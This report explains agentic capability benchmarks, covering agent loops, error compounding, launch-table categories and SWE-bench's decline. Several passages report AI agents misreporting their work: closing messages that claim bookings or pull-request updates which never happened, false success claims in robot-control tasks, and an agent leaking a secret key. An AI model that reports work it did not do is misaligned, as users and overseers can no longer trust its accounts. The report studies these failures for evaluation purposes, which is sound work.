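# Agentic capability evaluation: what tests of coding, search and computer use measure, and how they differ from tests of chat

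## How does testing an agent differ from testing a chatbot?

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. A chatbot is a language model that answers a person. An agent is a language model with tools that let it run a command, query a database or click a button, then read the result and use it to choose its next action. Developers test both chatbots and agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule, and publish the scores when they release a new model.

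Most early benchmarks tested single replies. A *chat-style evaluation* scores the text a model writes. An *agentic evaluation* puts the model in an environment, such as a code repository, a web browser or a company's records, lets it take many actions there, and scores it mainly on what it achieves. The distinction matters because a model can write a good account of work it has not done.

### Grading a reply

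The simplest chat-style test is an exam with an answer key. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. One question asks how many numbers there are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, and offers 75, 76, 22 and 23. The test is scored automatically. Each prompt ends with the word "Answer:", the model assigns a probability to each of the letters A, B, C and D, and the most likely letter counts as its answer. Guessing earns 25%. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, compared with an estimated 89.8% for human experts. Such a test is easy to run and repeat, but it can only include questions that have one correct option.

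One of the 80 problems in MT-Bench, a chatbot test, asks the model to write a travel post about Hawaii, then to rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. This task has no single correct answer, so in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had another language model, GPT-4, judge the responses by either comparing two or scoring one on its own. GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other. But when the researchers swapped the order of two very similar answers, which should not matter, GPT-4 kept its verdict in only 65% of cases.

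The remaining approach is to ask people which reply they prefer. On the website Chatbot Arena, which Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe in detail, a visitor types any prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can vote for either answer, call a tie, or reject both, and learns the models' names only afterwards. To turn votes into a ranking, the site gives each model a strength ξ and assumes that model *a* beats model *b* with probability

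1 / (1 + e^(ξ_b − ξ_a)).

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning a vote, and a lead of 1 gives the stronger model a 73% chance. The ranking uses whichever strengths best fit the recorded votes. The site had about 240,000 votes by January 2024 and, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), more than 3 million by the following year. Its questions stay fresh because visitors write them. But the votes measure visitors' taste, which can change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses votes on models that never changed to argue that people's standards have risen.

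In all of these tests, the model's work is done once it finishes writing its text. Conversations in the 2024 Chatbot Arena data averaged 1.3 turns.

### One trial, step by step

Booking a flight is a convenient task for testing an agent because it leaves a record that a program can inspect. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an airline with a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent can access the database only through 13 tools, six of which can change it. It also receives a policy document with the airline's rules. A second language model plays the customer, following a script that the agent never sees.

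A *task* is one test problem with defined starting conditions and success criteria. Here it consists of the database, the customer's script and the changes that a correct agent would make. A *trial* is one attempt at a task. Models behave differently from one attempt to the next, so testers often run several trials and report the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@k) or that all of them do (pass^k). *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) names some of the tools in the airline part of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and with them a simple trial might go like this:

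1. The instruction arrives. The customer asks for a seat from New York to Seattle on a certain day. The agent does not yet know the customer's details or which flights exist.
2. The agent makes its first observations. It calls `get_user_details` to read the customer's profile and `search_direct_flight` to see what is available.
3. Once the customer has chosen a flight and agreed to the price, the agent calls the tool `book_reservation`, filling in the flight, the payment method and the number of bags to pay for.
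4. The environment changes, or fails to. With a valid payment method the database gains a reservation. With one that is missing from the customer's profile, the tool returns an error message and the database stays as it was.
5. The agent reads the tool's response, which is a new observation. After an error it has to work out the cause and try again.
6. A careful agent now checks its work by reading the reservation back and comparing it with the request and the policy. Nothing in the test forces it to.
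7. The agent finishes by telling the customer about the booking, and the simulated customer ends the conversation.
8. A program grades the trial. It compares the final database with the state that the correct actions would have produced, and it searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed. The trial passes only if both are right.

Steps 2 to 6 form the *agent loop*: observe, act, observe again. A long task may send the agent round it hundreds of times.

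The *transcript* is the full record of a trial, including every message, tool call and result. The *outcome* is the state of the environment when the trial ends. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the difference with a flight booking. The agent may tell the customer at the end of the transcript that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The *grader*, which can be code, another model or a person, decides whether the trial succeeded. The *harness*, or scaffold, is the software around the model that gives it tools, runs its actions and manages its memory, so an agentic score measures the model and harness together.

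An agent may make a reservation but get the details wrong. The simulated airline allows a different number of free bags for each membership tier and cabin class, and the booking tool does not enforce the rule. An agent that enters the wrong number gets no error message, and it fails the test even though its confirmation sounds truthful.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) used published τ²-bench transcripts from eight model families to measure how often an agent's closing message disagrees with the database. Of 1,797 airline trials, 393 failed, and in 45% of those failures, or about one in ten of all airline trials, the agent's last message claimed a completed action. Across all domains, the share of failures with such a claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. Advani classified the messages by searching for telltale phrases, a crude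 method that nonetheless matched human readers on 91.5% of a sample of 200. In the telecom domain, where the simulated customer can also inspect the state, the share fell to 3%. This is consistent with the idea that an independent check discourages false claims, but a single domain with 15 cases cannot establish it.

The same gap appears outside customer service. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported "Done". It had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, but the pull request it was meant to update tracked a branch in a contributor's copy. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), where agents write code to control a robot, three agents built on the Astra and Opus models wrongly claimed success in 15% to 34% of their failed attempts. A test that graded only the final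 message would have no way to check these reports.

### What observing, acting and verifying add

An MMLU question gives the model all the information it will get, whereas an agent has to notice what information it is missing and then find it. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a benchmark of 108 long tasks on a desktop computer, includes an expense claim for which the receipts are in an email account, the charges are in a bank account, and the employee details are only in an earlier report. A new email can arrive partway through the task and change what the claim should contain. A model that can understand every document perfectly can still fail because it never opened one of them or checked its inbox only once.

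An agent's bad action changes the conditions for every later step, whereas a reader can ignore a chatbot's bad reply. Sometimes the agent cannot undo the action. In the retail part of τ-bench, for example, an agent may modify a pending order only once. Actions can also cause damage unrelated to the goal. In one case from OSWorld 2.0, an agent published a code repository, as the task required, but leaked a secret key in one of the repository's files. A grader that checked only whether the repository was published would pass that trial, so the benchmark audits side effects separately on some tasks.

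To verify an action, an agent has to check its result, not just the signal that it went through. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tests this by tampering with websites. In one task, the agent must return a purchase, and the altered site sends back a forged success response. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted the response and reported the task complete at its fifth step, without opening the order to check its status. In a chat-style test, the model can usually check its answer only against its own reasoning.

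Recognizing that a task is finished is a separate skill from completing it. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents in simulated physical spaces, InternVL3.5-38B reached the required state in 399 episodes but failed to report completion in 201 of them, mostly because it kept moving around. Gemini 3.1 Pro made this error in only 4 episodes. If a test requires a report as well as a result, some low scores may therefore partly reflect tasks that the agent completed but did not report.

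All this makes agentic tests expensive. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) estimates that running Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs $0.006 per MMLU question and $1.19 per SWE-bench Verified task, about 200 times as much. In SWE-bench Verified, the agent repairs a real bug in a Python project, and the project's tests grade the repair. This requires a working software environment, while MMLU requires only access to the model. Tasks in OSWorld 2.0 cost from about $2 with MiniMax M3 to $76 with Claude Opus 4.8, so a single run of the whole benchmark with the most expensive configuration costs roughly $8,200.

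| | Chat-style evaluation | Agentic evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A prompt that usually contains all the model will be told | An instruction, a set of tools and an environment that holds the rest |
| Number of steps | One reply, or a few turns | From a handful of actions to several hundred |
| What the grader examines | The text of the reply | Mainly the outcome, sometimes the transcript too |
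| What can go wrong | A false, poor or unwelcome answer | Also missed information, wrong or harmful actions, unnoticed errors, and stopping too early or not at all |
| Cost per problem | $0.006 (MMLU, Claude Sonnet 4.5) | $1.19 (SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5); about $2 to $76 (OSWorld 2.0, various models) |

### How errors accumulate

Long tasks are harder partly because each added step is another chance to fail. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and one wrong step ruins the task, it completes a task of *t* steps with probability *p^t*.

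Tasks in the original OSWorld benchmark took agents about 30 steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete about 74% of them (0.99^30). In OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps per task with its reasoning set to the maximum. An agent with the same 99% accuracy per step would complete about 4% of tasks that long (0.99^318).

If the agent catches and repairs nine errors in ten, a step does lasting harm only when the agent errs (1 in 100) and then misses the error (1 in 10), which is a 1 in 1,000 chance per step. The success rate over 318 steps is then 0.999^318, or about 73%, so repairing errors almost offsets the tenfold increase in length.

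Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how many steps a task can have before the success rate falls to *s*. The answer is ln *s* / ln *p*. For a 50% success rate, this gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. On an exam of single questions, these two agents would score less than one percentage point apart, a difference hardly anyone would notice. This is the best reason to expect that chat-style scores will understate some improvements in agents.

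The calculation makes the strong assumptions that every step has the same chance of failure, whatever happened before it, and that any unrepaired error makes the task fail. It also assumes that repairs take no extra steps and never introduce new mistakes. The figure of nine errors in ten is illustrative, not measured from any model.

Real agents don't fit these assumptions, and they can do better or worse than the formula predicts. Many steps are harmless. Waiting made up 13.9% of all actions in the OSWorld 2.0 analysis, and a misplaced click may take only another click to fix, so the formula can underestimate an agent's chance of success. But errors can also make further errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models were almost always right on the first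 turn, but the accuracy of even the best, Qwen3-32B answering without prior reasoning, fell below 50% within 15 turns. The researchers then rewrote the conversation history to include a chosen share of wrong totals. The more wrong totals a model saw in its own past answers, the worse it did at turn 100, so the length of the conversation could not be the whole explanation. Models that reason before answering did not show this effect, so it is less of a worry for current agents than for older ones.

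Task length can also affect how accurately a model carries out the same steps. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, had two reasoning models carry out the same opening steps, once as the whole task and once as the first half of a task twice as long. In all four experiments, the models did the shared steps less accurately in the longer version. The largest part of the drop seemed to come from the longer task's longer lists. The task was artificial, but the result suggests that a model's *p* is not fixed, so one can't simply measure it on short tasks and raise it to a power to predict success on longer ones.

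Data from more realistic tasks has not settled the matter. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) examined results from METR, an organisation that measures how agents' success rates fall on tasks that take humans longer. The results fitted fairly well with a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. Under that model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so 50% becomes 25%. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. He dropped the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton found that a risk that falls as the task proceeds fitted better.

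Zhao objects that such curves cannot show what happens within a task, because they mix easy tasks with hard ones. In an invented example, an agent has 99.9% accuracy per step on half of the tasks and 98% on the other half, and neither rate changes during a task. It will complete about 76% of tasks at 30 steps and 36% at 318 steps. Someone who fitted a single constant rate to the 30-step result would expect only 5% at 318 steps, and might conclude that the agent grows more reliable as it works. But nearly all the long successes come from the easier half. Zhao proves that a broad class of curves has this ambiguity, however precisely one measures them, and that resolving it requires repeated trials of the same task or scores for individual steps.

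The most important part of the calculation is how well agents repair their errors, and the evidence on this is mixed. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared failed attempts by an early version of GPT-4 with those of a later model, and found the later one much better at adapting to a mistake instead of repeating the failed action. A year later, the OSWorld 2.0 analysis still found that recovery and repair together made up less than 7% of agents' activity. This low share probably doesn't mean that there was little to repair, since the best configuration fully completed only 20.6% of tasks.

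### Tests that fall between the two

A chatbot that searches the web once before answering has completed one round of the agent loop, since it has used a tool and read the result. But it has changed nothing in the world, and a grader will normally read its answer as text, so testing it is closer to testing chat. Such a test can also check whether the model was right to search at all. Anthropic built tests of this sort for its Claude chatbot, with some questions that call for a search, such as one about the weather, and others that do not, such as who founded Apple. The developers needed both because a model tuned only on questions that call for a search might learn to search for everything.

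Similarly, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard tests whether a model can write a single correct call to a piece of software, with the right values filled in. Song and colleagues class it as non-agentic, and it costs $0.008 per problem, close to the cost of MMLU. A booking agent needs to be able to write a correct call to `book_reservation`, but a model that can do this may still fail to look up the customer first or notice an error message afterwards.

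A test can also combine long agentic work with chat-style judging. In *DSArena* (2026), agents take a data-science problem through cleaning, modelling and interpretation and produce a complete report, as a PDF or slides. People then vote between two reports without knowing which models made them. Voting suits this work because a good analysis has no single correct end state for a program to check. But voters may reward a well-presented report built on a faulty calculation, so the platform also records measurements of how the analysis ran.

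## How do developers divide capability into categories?

When a company releases a language model, it usually publishes a launch table comparing the new model's scores with those of older models and a few rivals. Most launch tables group the scores under headings such as "agentic coding" and "computer use". Developers have no shared standard for these headings, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google often put the same benchmark under different ones.

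### The same tests under different headings

Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, for a model launched on 9 November 2026, sorts 14 benchmarks under 11 labels: agentic coding, agentic search, agentic scientific research, computer use, business workflows, knowledge work, cybersecurity, protein design, robotics, multidisciplinary reasoning and visual chart recognition. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, sorts 40 rows into nine groups: computer use, professional, coding, academic, science and health, cybersecurity, alignment, long context and abstract reasoning. Google DeepMind publishes a separate table for each release in its Gemini 4 family. The table for Gemini 4 Neon, recent enough to include OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, released on 17 November, has eight headings, including agentic coding, knowledge work, reasoning and multimodal understanding, which covers images, charts and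 video.

Of these three tables, only Anthropic's has a heading for search. OpenAI reports a search benchmark, BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find facts that are hard to find on the web, but lists it under "professional", along with tests of computer-aided design and reading sheet music. Terminal-Bench-Science, in which an agent does scientific work by typing commands, is under "academic" in OpenAI's table, "agentic scientific research" in Anthropic's and "science and math" in Google's.

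Anthropic does not categorize tests consistently across its documents. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 puts Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, under "agentic search". Ten weeks later, the launch table for the next model, Fable 5.2, put it under "multidisciplinary reasoning". Both labels are reasonable, because the model answers academic questions but can use tools to look things up. The system card also puts OSWorld, a test of desktop tasks, under "multimodal", while the launch table puts it under "computer use". The card lists ProgramBench, a programming test, under "long context", and a version of it for teams of agents under "multi-agent".

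The choice of heading can change how a model seems to compare with its rivals. OpenAI lists Agents' Last Exam under computer use, and so does Google in its table for Gemini 4 Carbon. But Google lists it under knowledge work in its tables for two other models, Neon and Hydrogen. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) likewise describes it as a test of multistep professional work. Carbon beats every rival in its table on Agents' Last Exam, with 77.4%, but on OSWorld 2.1 it scores 81.5%, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.2%. Counting the exam as computer use therefore gives Carbon a win and a loss in that category instead of only a loss. Self-interest doesn't explain Google's switch to knowledge work very well, since it leaves Hydrogen's table with a single computer use row, in which Hydrogen loses to Claude Sonnet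 5.5. Neon's table has no computer use heading.

### Subject, interface, operation and use

Developers' headings classify capabilities in several different ways. "Coding" and "science" name subjects. "Computer use" names an interface, where the agent works through a screen as a person would, instead of through a terminal or written questions. "Reasoning" names a mental operation. "Knowledge work", "business workflows" and "professional" describe economic uses, roughly what someone might pay the model to do.

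Every benchmark has a subject, an interface and an operation, so it usually fits under more than one heading.

| Benchmark | Subject | Interface | Main mental operation | Developers' headings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode | Software | Code repository | Planning and checking a change | Coding; agentic coding |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Science | Terminal | Carrying out and checking an analysis | Academic; agentic scientific research; science and math |
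| BrowseComp | Any topic | Web search | Finding and combining clues | Professional; agentic search |
| OSWorld | Office and everyday tasks | Screen, mouse and keyboard | Reading the screen and planning ahead | Computer use; multimodal |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Many academic fields | Written questions, plus tools | Expert reasoning and recall | Academic; multidisciplinary reasoning; agentic search |
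| ARC-AGI-3 | None outside the puzzles | Interactive puzzle levels | Working out unfamiliar rules | Abstract reasoning |

Terminal-Bench-Science has an interface similar to FrontierCode's but covers a different subject. It overlaps in subject with Humanity's Last Exam, but the work is very different. The word "agentic" describes how a test runs, and developers apply it unevenly. ARC-AGI-3 is an agentic evaluation because a model has to act many times in a changing environment, but OpenAI files it under "abstract reasoning". In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, from July 2026, Anthropic groups it with OSWorld 2.0 and a test of business tasks as "knowledge work and problem-solving tasks".

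A heading can therefore cover tests that have little in common. OpenAI's "academic" group contains Terminal-Bench-Science and three sets of exam-style questions. Between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the Terminal-Bench-Science score in OpenAI's table rose from 21.4% to 52.6%, while no exam score changed by more than 1.2 percentage points. One of the exams, GPQA Diamond, had little room to rise from 92.6%, but Humanity's Last Exam was at only 63.8%. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of general terminal work that OpenAI lists under "coding", rose from 44.5% to 55.8%. This suggests that Terminal-Bench-Science has more in common with other terminal tests than with the exams in its group. The shared interface can't fully explain the scores, though, because Claude Opus 5 came within about 3 points of Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but was 23 points behind on the science version.

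Economic categories are the loosest, because almost any skill is useful in some profession. OpenAI's "professional" group includes the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several kinds of test.

### How the labels changed their meaning

By mid-2025, the word "agentic" appeared in the full title of a major technical report, the Gemini Team's *Gemini 2.5* (2025). When Anthropic and Google released new models that November, "agentic coding" meant the bug-repair test SWE-bench Verified. ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* and VentureBeat's coverage of Gemini 3 Pro both use the term this way.

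VentureBeat's example of "agentic computer use" was ScreenSpot-Pro, on which Google's score had risen from 11.4% to 72.7%. This test measures whether a model can locate an item in a screenshot, a skill that a computer-using agent needs, but the model doesn't have to complete a task. OpenAI still listed it under computer use in September 2026. In Claw Times' account of the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, "agentic search" meant BrowseComp.

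The category labels have mostly stayed the same while the benchmarks behind them have changed. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's July 2026 table for Claude Opus 5 used DeepSWE v1.1 for agentic coding and GDPval-AA v2 for knowledge work. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives the model's agentic search score as 90.8%, the same as its BrowseComp score in OpenAI's table, so the search test was probably BrowseComp. By November Anthropic had replaced all three tests.

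| Label | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic coding | SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE v1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0, FrontierSWE v2 |
| Agentic search | BrowseComp | BrowseComp | WANDR |
| Computer use | ScreenSpot-Pro, OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0 | OSWorld 2.1 |
| Knowledge work | GDPval | GDPval-AA v2 | AA-Briefcase v1.1, Remote Labor Index |

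Developers probably made most of these changes because the older tests had become too easy. gentic.news' *GPT-5.5* implies a record of 95% on SWE-bench Verified, held by Claude Fable 5. On BrowseComp, the four models with scores in OpenAI's table all fell between 87.4% and 91.5%. Anthropic's three models are further apart on WANDR, from 68.7% to 82.1%. But Anthropic's table has no WANDR scores for OpenAI or Google, so the new row can't be used to compare Anthropic's models with other developers'.

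The changes also mean that scores under the same label can't be compared directly over time. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on the standard test of agentic coding in November 2025, and a year later the much stronger Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0.

### Who chooses the rows

Developers choose the benchmarks and sometimes build them. Eight of the 40 rows in OpenAI's table have "internal" in their names. Google's tables include the Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark, which Google DeepMind launched in November with the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Google's model leads in both tables where the benchmark appears. A developer may know better than anyone which skills its customers need, but it can also tune a model towards a test it designed, and outsiders may be unable to repeat the result.

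The developer also chooses which rival models to include in the comparison. Google compares Neon with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol but leaves out Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google may be comparing models of similar price, but a reader who sees Neon ahead in most rows could easily conclude that it is the strongest available.

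Developers publish some results in which a competitor's model beats their own. Of OpenAI's 40 rows, 27 include scores for other companies' models, and GPT-6 Astra trails at least one of those models in five. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, it scored 57.2% and Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. Anthropic's November table includes AutomationBench, the test of business tasks, on which Gemini 4 Carbon beat Fable 5.2 by 53.9% to 51.4%. This is evidence that developers don't omit every unfavorable result, but readers still can't tell which tests a developer ran and left out.

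GDPval illustrates how hard it is to tell why a developer left out a test. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025, Fortune (2025) singled out the model's performance on GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of professional tasks. By September 2026, OpenAI had dropped the test from its launch table. In the meantime, Claude Opus 5 had taken the lead on GDPval-AA v2, the version that Artificial Analysis runs, with a rating of 1,861 against 1,736 for GPT-5.6 Sol. I put more weight on the ordinary turnover of benchmarks than on the possibility that OpenAI dropped a test it had started to lose, because Anthropic, which was winning, had also dropped the test from its launch table by November.

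Outside testers provide a partial check on developers' claims, because they run the same tests whether or not the results suit the developer. According to Newsroom America's summary of the GPT-6.2 launch, OpenAI said that Astra writes cleaner code. On Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, Astra scored no higher than its predecessor, and Sol scored 3 points lower than the model it replaced. OpenAI's claim and these scores could both be right, because cleaner code does not necessarily raise a score for completing tasks.

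### What a blank cell means

A dash in a launch table means that the developer gives no score, not that the model scored zero. Dashes are common. In OpenAI's table, 13 of the 40 rows have no score for any other company's model, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the only Google model included, has scores in just eight rows. In Anthropic's table, Gemini 4 Carbon has no score on seven of the 14 benchmarks.

Some scores are probably missing because of timing. OpenAI reports a score of 67.0 for GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis coding index but gives none for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on the day of the launch, ranks Fable 5.1 first with 70. The omission makes Astra look better, but Fable 5.1 was only days old. OpenAI also published Fable 5.1's score on the broader Intelligence Index, where Fable 5.1 beat Astra by 65.7 to 61.2, which makes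 deliberate concealment less likely.

A developer may also leave a cell blank because the available score isn't comparable. OpenAI explains in a footnote that its OSWorld 2.0 scores for Claude come from the official settings, while Anthropic used modified tasks and grading in its system card for Fable 5.1. This probably explains the dash for Fable 5.1 in that row, though cost could be another reason, since OSWorld 2.0 is expensive to run. Developers also leave gaps for their own models. OpenAI gives no score for GPT-5.6 Sol on Humanity's Last Exam, and The Decoder noted that Anthropic had no ARC-AGI-3 result for Fable 5.

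As a safeguard, Fable 5.2 passes many biology and cybersecurity questions to weaker models, so a score in those fields would partly measure the weaker models. For two cybersecurity tests and one protein design test, Anthropic fills the Fable 5.2 column with scores from Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, and only approved users can access it. Anthropic marks the substitution in each cell, but someone who reads only the column heading will credit Fable 5.2 with results that its ordinary users may not be able to get.

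Even when a row in a table has a score for every model, the scores may not be comparable. On CyScenarioBench, one of the two cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's table lists 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but according to a footnote, each lab's scores come from different tasks. OpenAI noted that Fable 5.2's results on Agents' Last Exam leave out nine tasks in which a fallback model was used. On the offline set of OSWorld 2.1, Anthropic reports 83.5% for Fable 5.1 and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra, while Google reports 76.8% for Fable 5.1 and 80.9% for Astra, probably because their figures come from runs with different settings.

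## What does an agentic coding score measure?

Agentic coding tests grew out of a simpler test, in which a model writes one short function from a description. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 such problems. One asks for a function that adds up all the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. Unit tests, an average of 7.7 per problem, check the model's function by running it on inputs with known answers. Earlier tests often compared the program's text with a reference solution, which works badly because two programs can look different and do the same thing. Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained on public code, solved 28.8% of the problems on the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none.

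HumanEval is a chat-style evaluation, even though a program grades the code, because the model writes its answer once without seeing whether it runs.

### From one function to a whole codebase

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its problems from real software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Users report bugs or request features in *issues*, and programmers respond with *pull requests*, which are proposed changes that the project's maintainers can accept or reject. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects and kept the 2,294 that resolved an issue and came with tests that the old code failed. The codebases average 438,000 lines, of which the human programmer changed about 33.

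The model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but never sees the tests that will grade its work. Some of these tests failed on the old code and check whether the change resolves the issue, while others passed on the old code and check whether the change has broken something else. A task counts as solved only if every test passes.

One task comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The issue complains that the login function `authenticate()` queries the database even when it has no username to look up. An agent might handle it like this:

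1. It searches the codebase for `authenticate` and finds the relevant version in the file `django/contrib/auth/backends.py`.
2. It reads the function. If the caller has supplied no username, the code looks for one under another label, since some websites have people log in with an email address. It then queries the database with whatever it has found, even if that is nothing.
3. It writes a short script that calls the function without a username, and confirms that a query takes place.
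4. It adds two lines that end the function early if the username or password is missing.
5. It runs its script again, then the project's existing tests, and submits the change.
6. The grader applies the change to a clean copy of the code and runs the hidden tests.

The human programmer put the two new lines after the search for another label. Putting them before it would also prevent the useless query, but it could lock out people who log in by email. The issue doesn't mention this risk, so the agent has to discover it by reading the code or running tests.

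The first SWE-bench results came from models answering in a single reply, not from agents. Jimenez and colleagues used a search program to pick files that resembled the issue, pasted them into the prompt and asked for the fix. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. At one prompt length, the search missed every file that needed changing in almost half of the tasks. But when the researchers supplied the right files, Claude 2 still solved only 4.8%, so finding the code was not the main obstacle. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) reports that SWE-agent, a later harness that gave a model tools for working in the codebase, reached 12.5%.

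### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

Some SWE-bench tasks were unfair. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of them, three per task. They flagged 38.3% for vague issue descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid fix. OpenAI removed every task that even one reviewer considered seriously flawed. In August 2024, OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of these with the best available harness, compared with 16% of the original set.

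Most of the 500 tasks were small. The reviewers estimated that a developer could finish 196 of them in under 15 minutes and that only 45 would take more than an hour. Deng and colleagues counted 161 that needed changes to just one or two lines.

The best score had reached 80.9% by November 2025, but progress was slowing, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were to blame. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, all of which had passed the earlier review. In one task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the issue, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails.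 Other tests check for features that are not in the issue. One pull request had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function, and its tests covered all three, but the task description included only one.

OpenAI's other reason was *contamination*, meaning that models had seen the tasks or their solutions in training. Given the Django task's ID and part of its issue, GPT-5.2 reproduced the file name and the two added lines, but put them before the search for another label. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also reproduced details of some fixes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers do the same.

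Scores kept rising anyway. R&D World reported that Claude Fable 5 reached 95% in June 2026, which is suspiciously high if OpenAI's audit was right. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, leaving 418 others. If Anthropic ran all 500, Fable 5 solved about 475, including at least 57 of the flawed ones, which OpenAI had described as extremely difficult or impossible to solve. Fable 5 may have remembered some of the answers or become good at guessing what the tests required, or the auditors may have been too pessimistic. We can't tell from the score which of these explanations is right.

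Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, once argued that a near-perfect score on SWE-bench Verified would be strong evidence that models can fix small to medium issues in Python projects without help. It now labels the benchmark "flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The conclusion about small fixes is probably still true, because current models also solve most of the larger tasks in DeepSWE, a newer test whose problems had not previously been public.

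### What the successors change

Some attempts to replace SWE-bench Verified keep its basic format but make the tasks larger and harder to memorize. Others test different kinds of work, and FrontierCode also grades code quality. The scores below are recent but come from different settings, so they should only be compared within a row, and with caution.

| Benchmark | The agent's job | What the score counts | Recent scores |
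|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Make a larger change to an existing project | Tasks solved | September 2026: Claude Fable 5.1 81.2% (maximum effort, five trials), GPT-5.6 Sol 64.6% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Complete an original task in an existing project | Tasks solved | September 2026: GPT-6 Astra 74.1% (best effort setting), Claude Fable 5.1 67.4% (five trials) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Do technical work from the command line | Tasks solved | September 2026: GPT-6 Astra 57.9% (best effort setting), Claude Fable 5.1 55.8% (maximum effort, 15 trials) |
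| ProgramBench | Rebuild a program without its source code | Hidden tests passed | September 2026: Claude Fable 5.1 87.6% (166 of 200 tasks, no time limit) |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Carry out a project lasting many hours | Average score per task | November 2026: Claude Fable 5.2 69.9%, GPT-6 Astra 65.5% (both at maximum effort) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Write a change fit to merge | Quality score | November 2026: Claude Fable 5.2 49.1% (xhigh effort), Claude Opus 5.5 45.5% |

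*Effort* is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before and between its actions. Claude Fable 5.1 has five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max.

SWE-bench Pro has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Deng and colleagues left out trivial edits, and the human solutions average 107 lines across 4.1 files. They tell the agent which function and class names the tests expect, to avoid the naming problem that OpenAI found. They also add a list of requirements to each issue. These additions make the grading fairer, but the agent no longer has to work out what an unclear request means.

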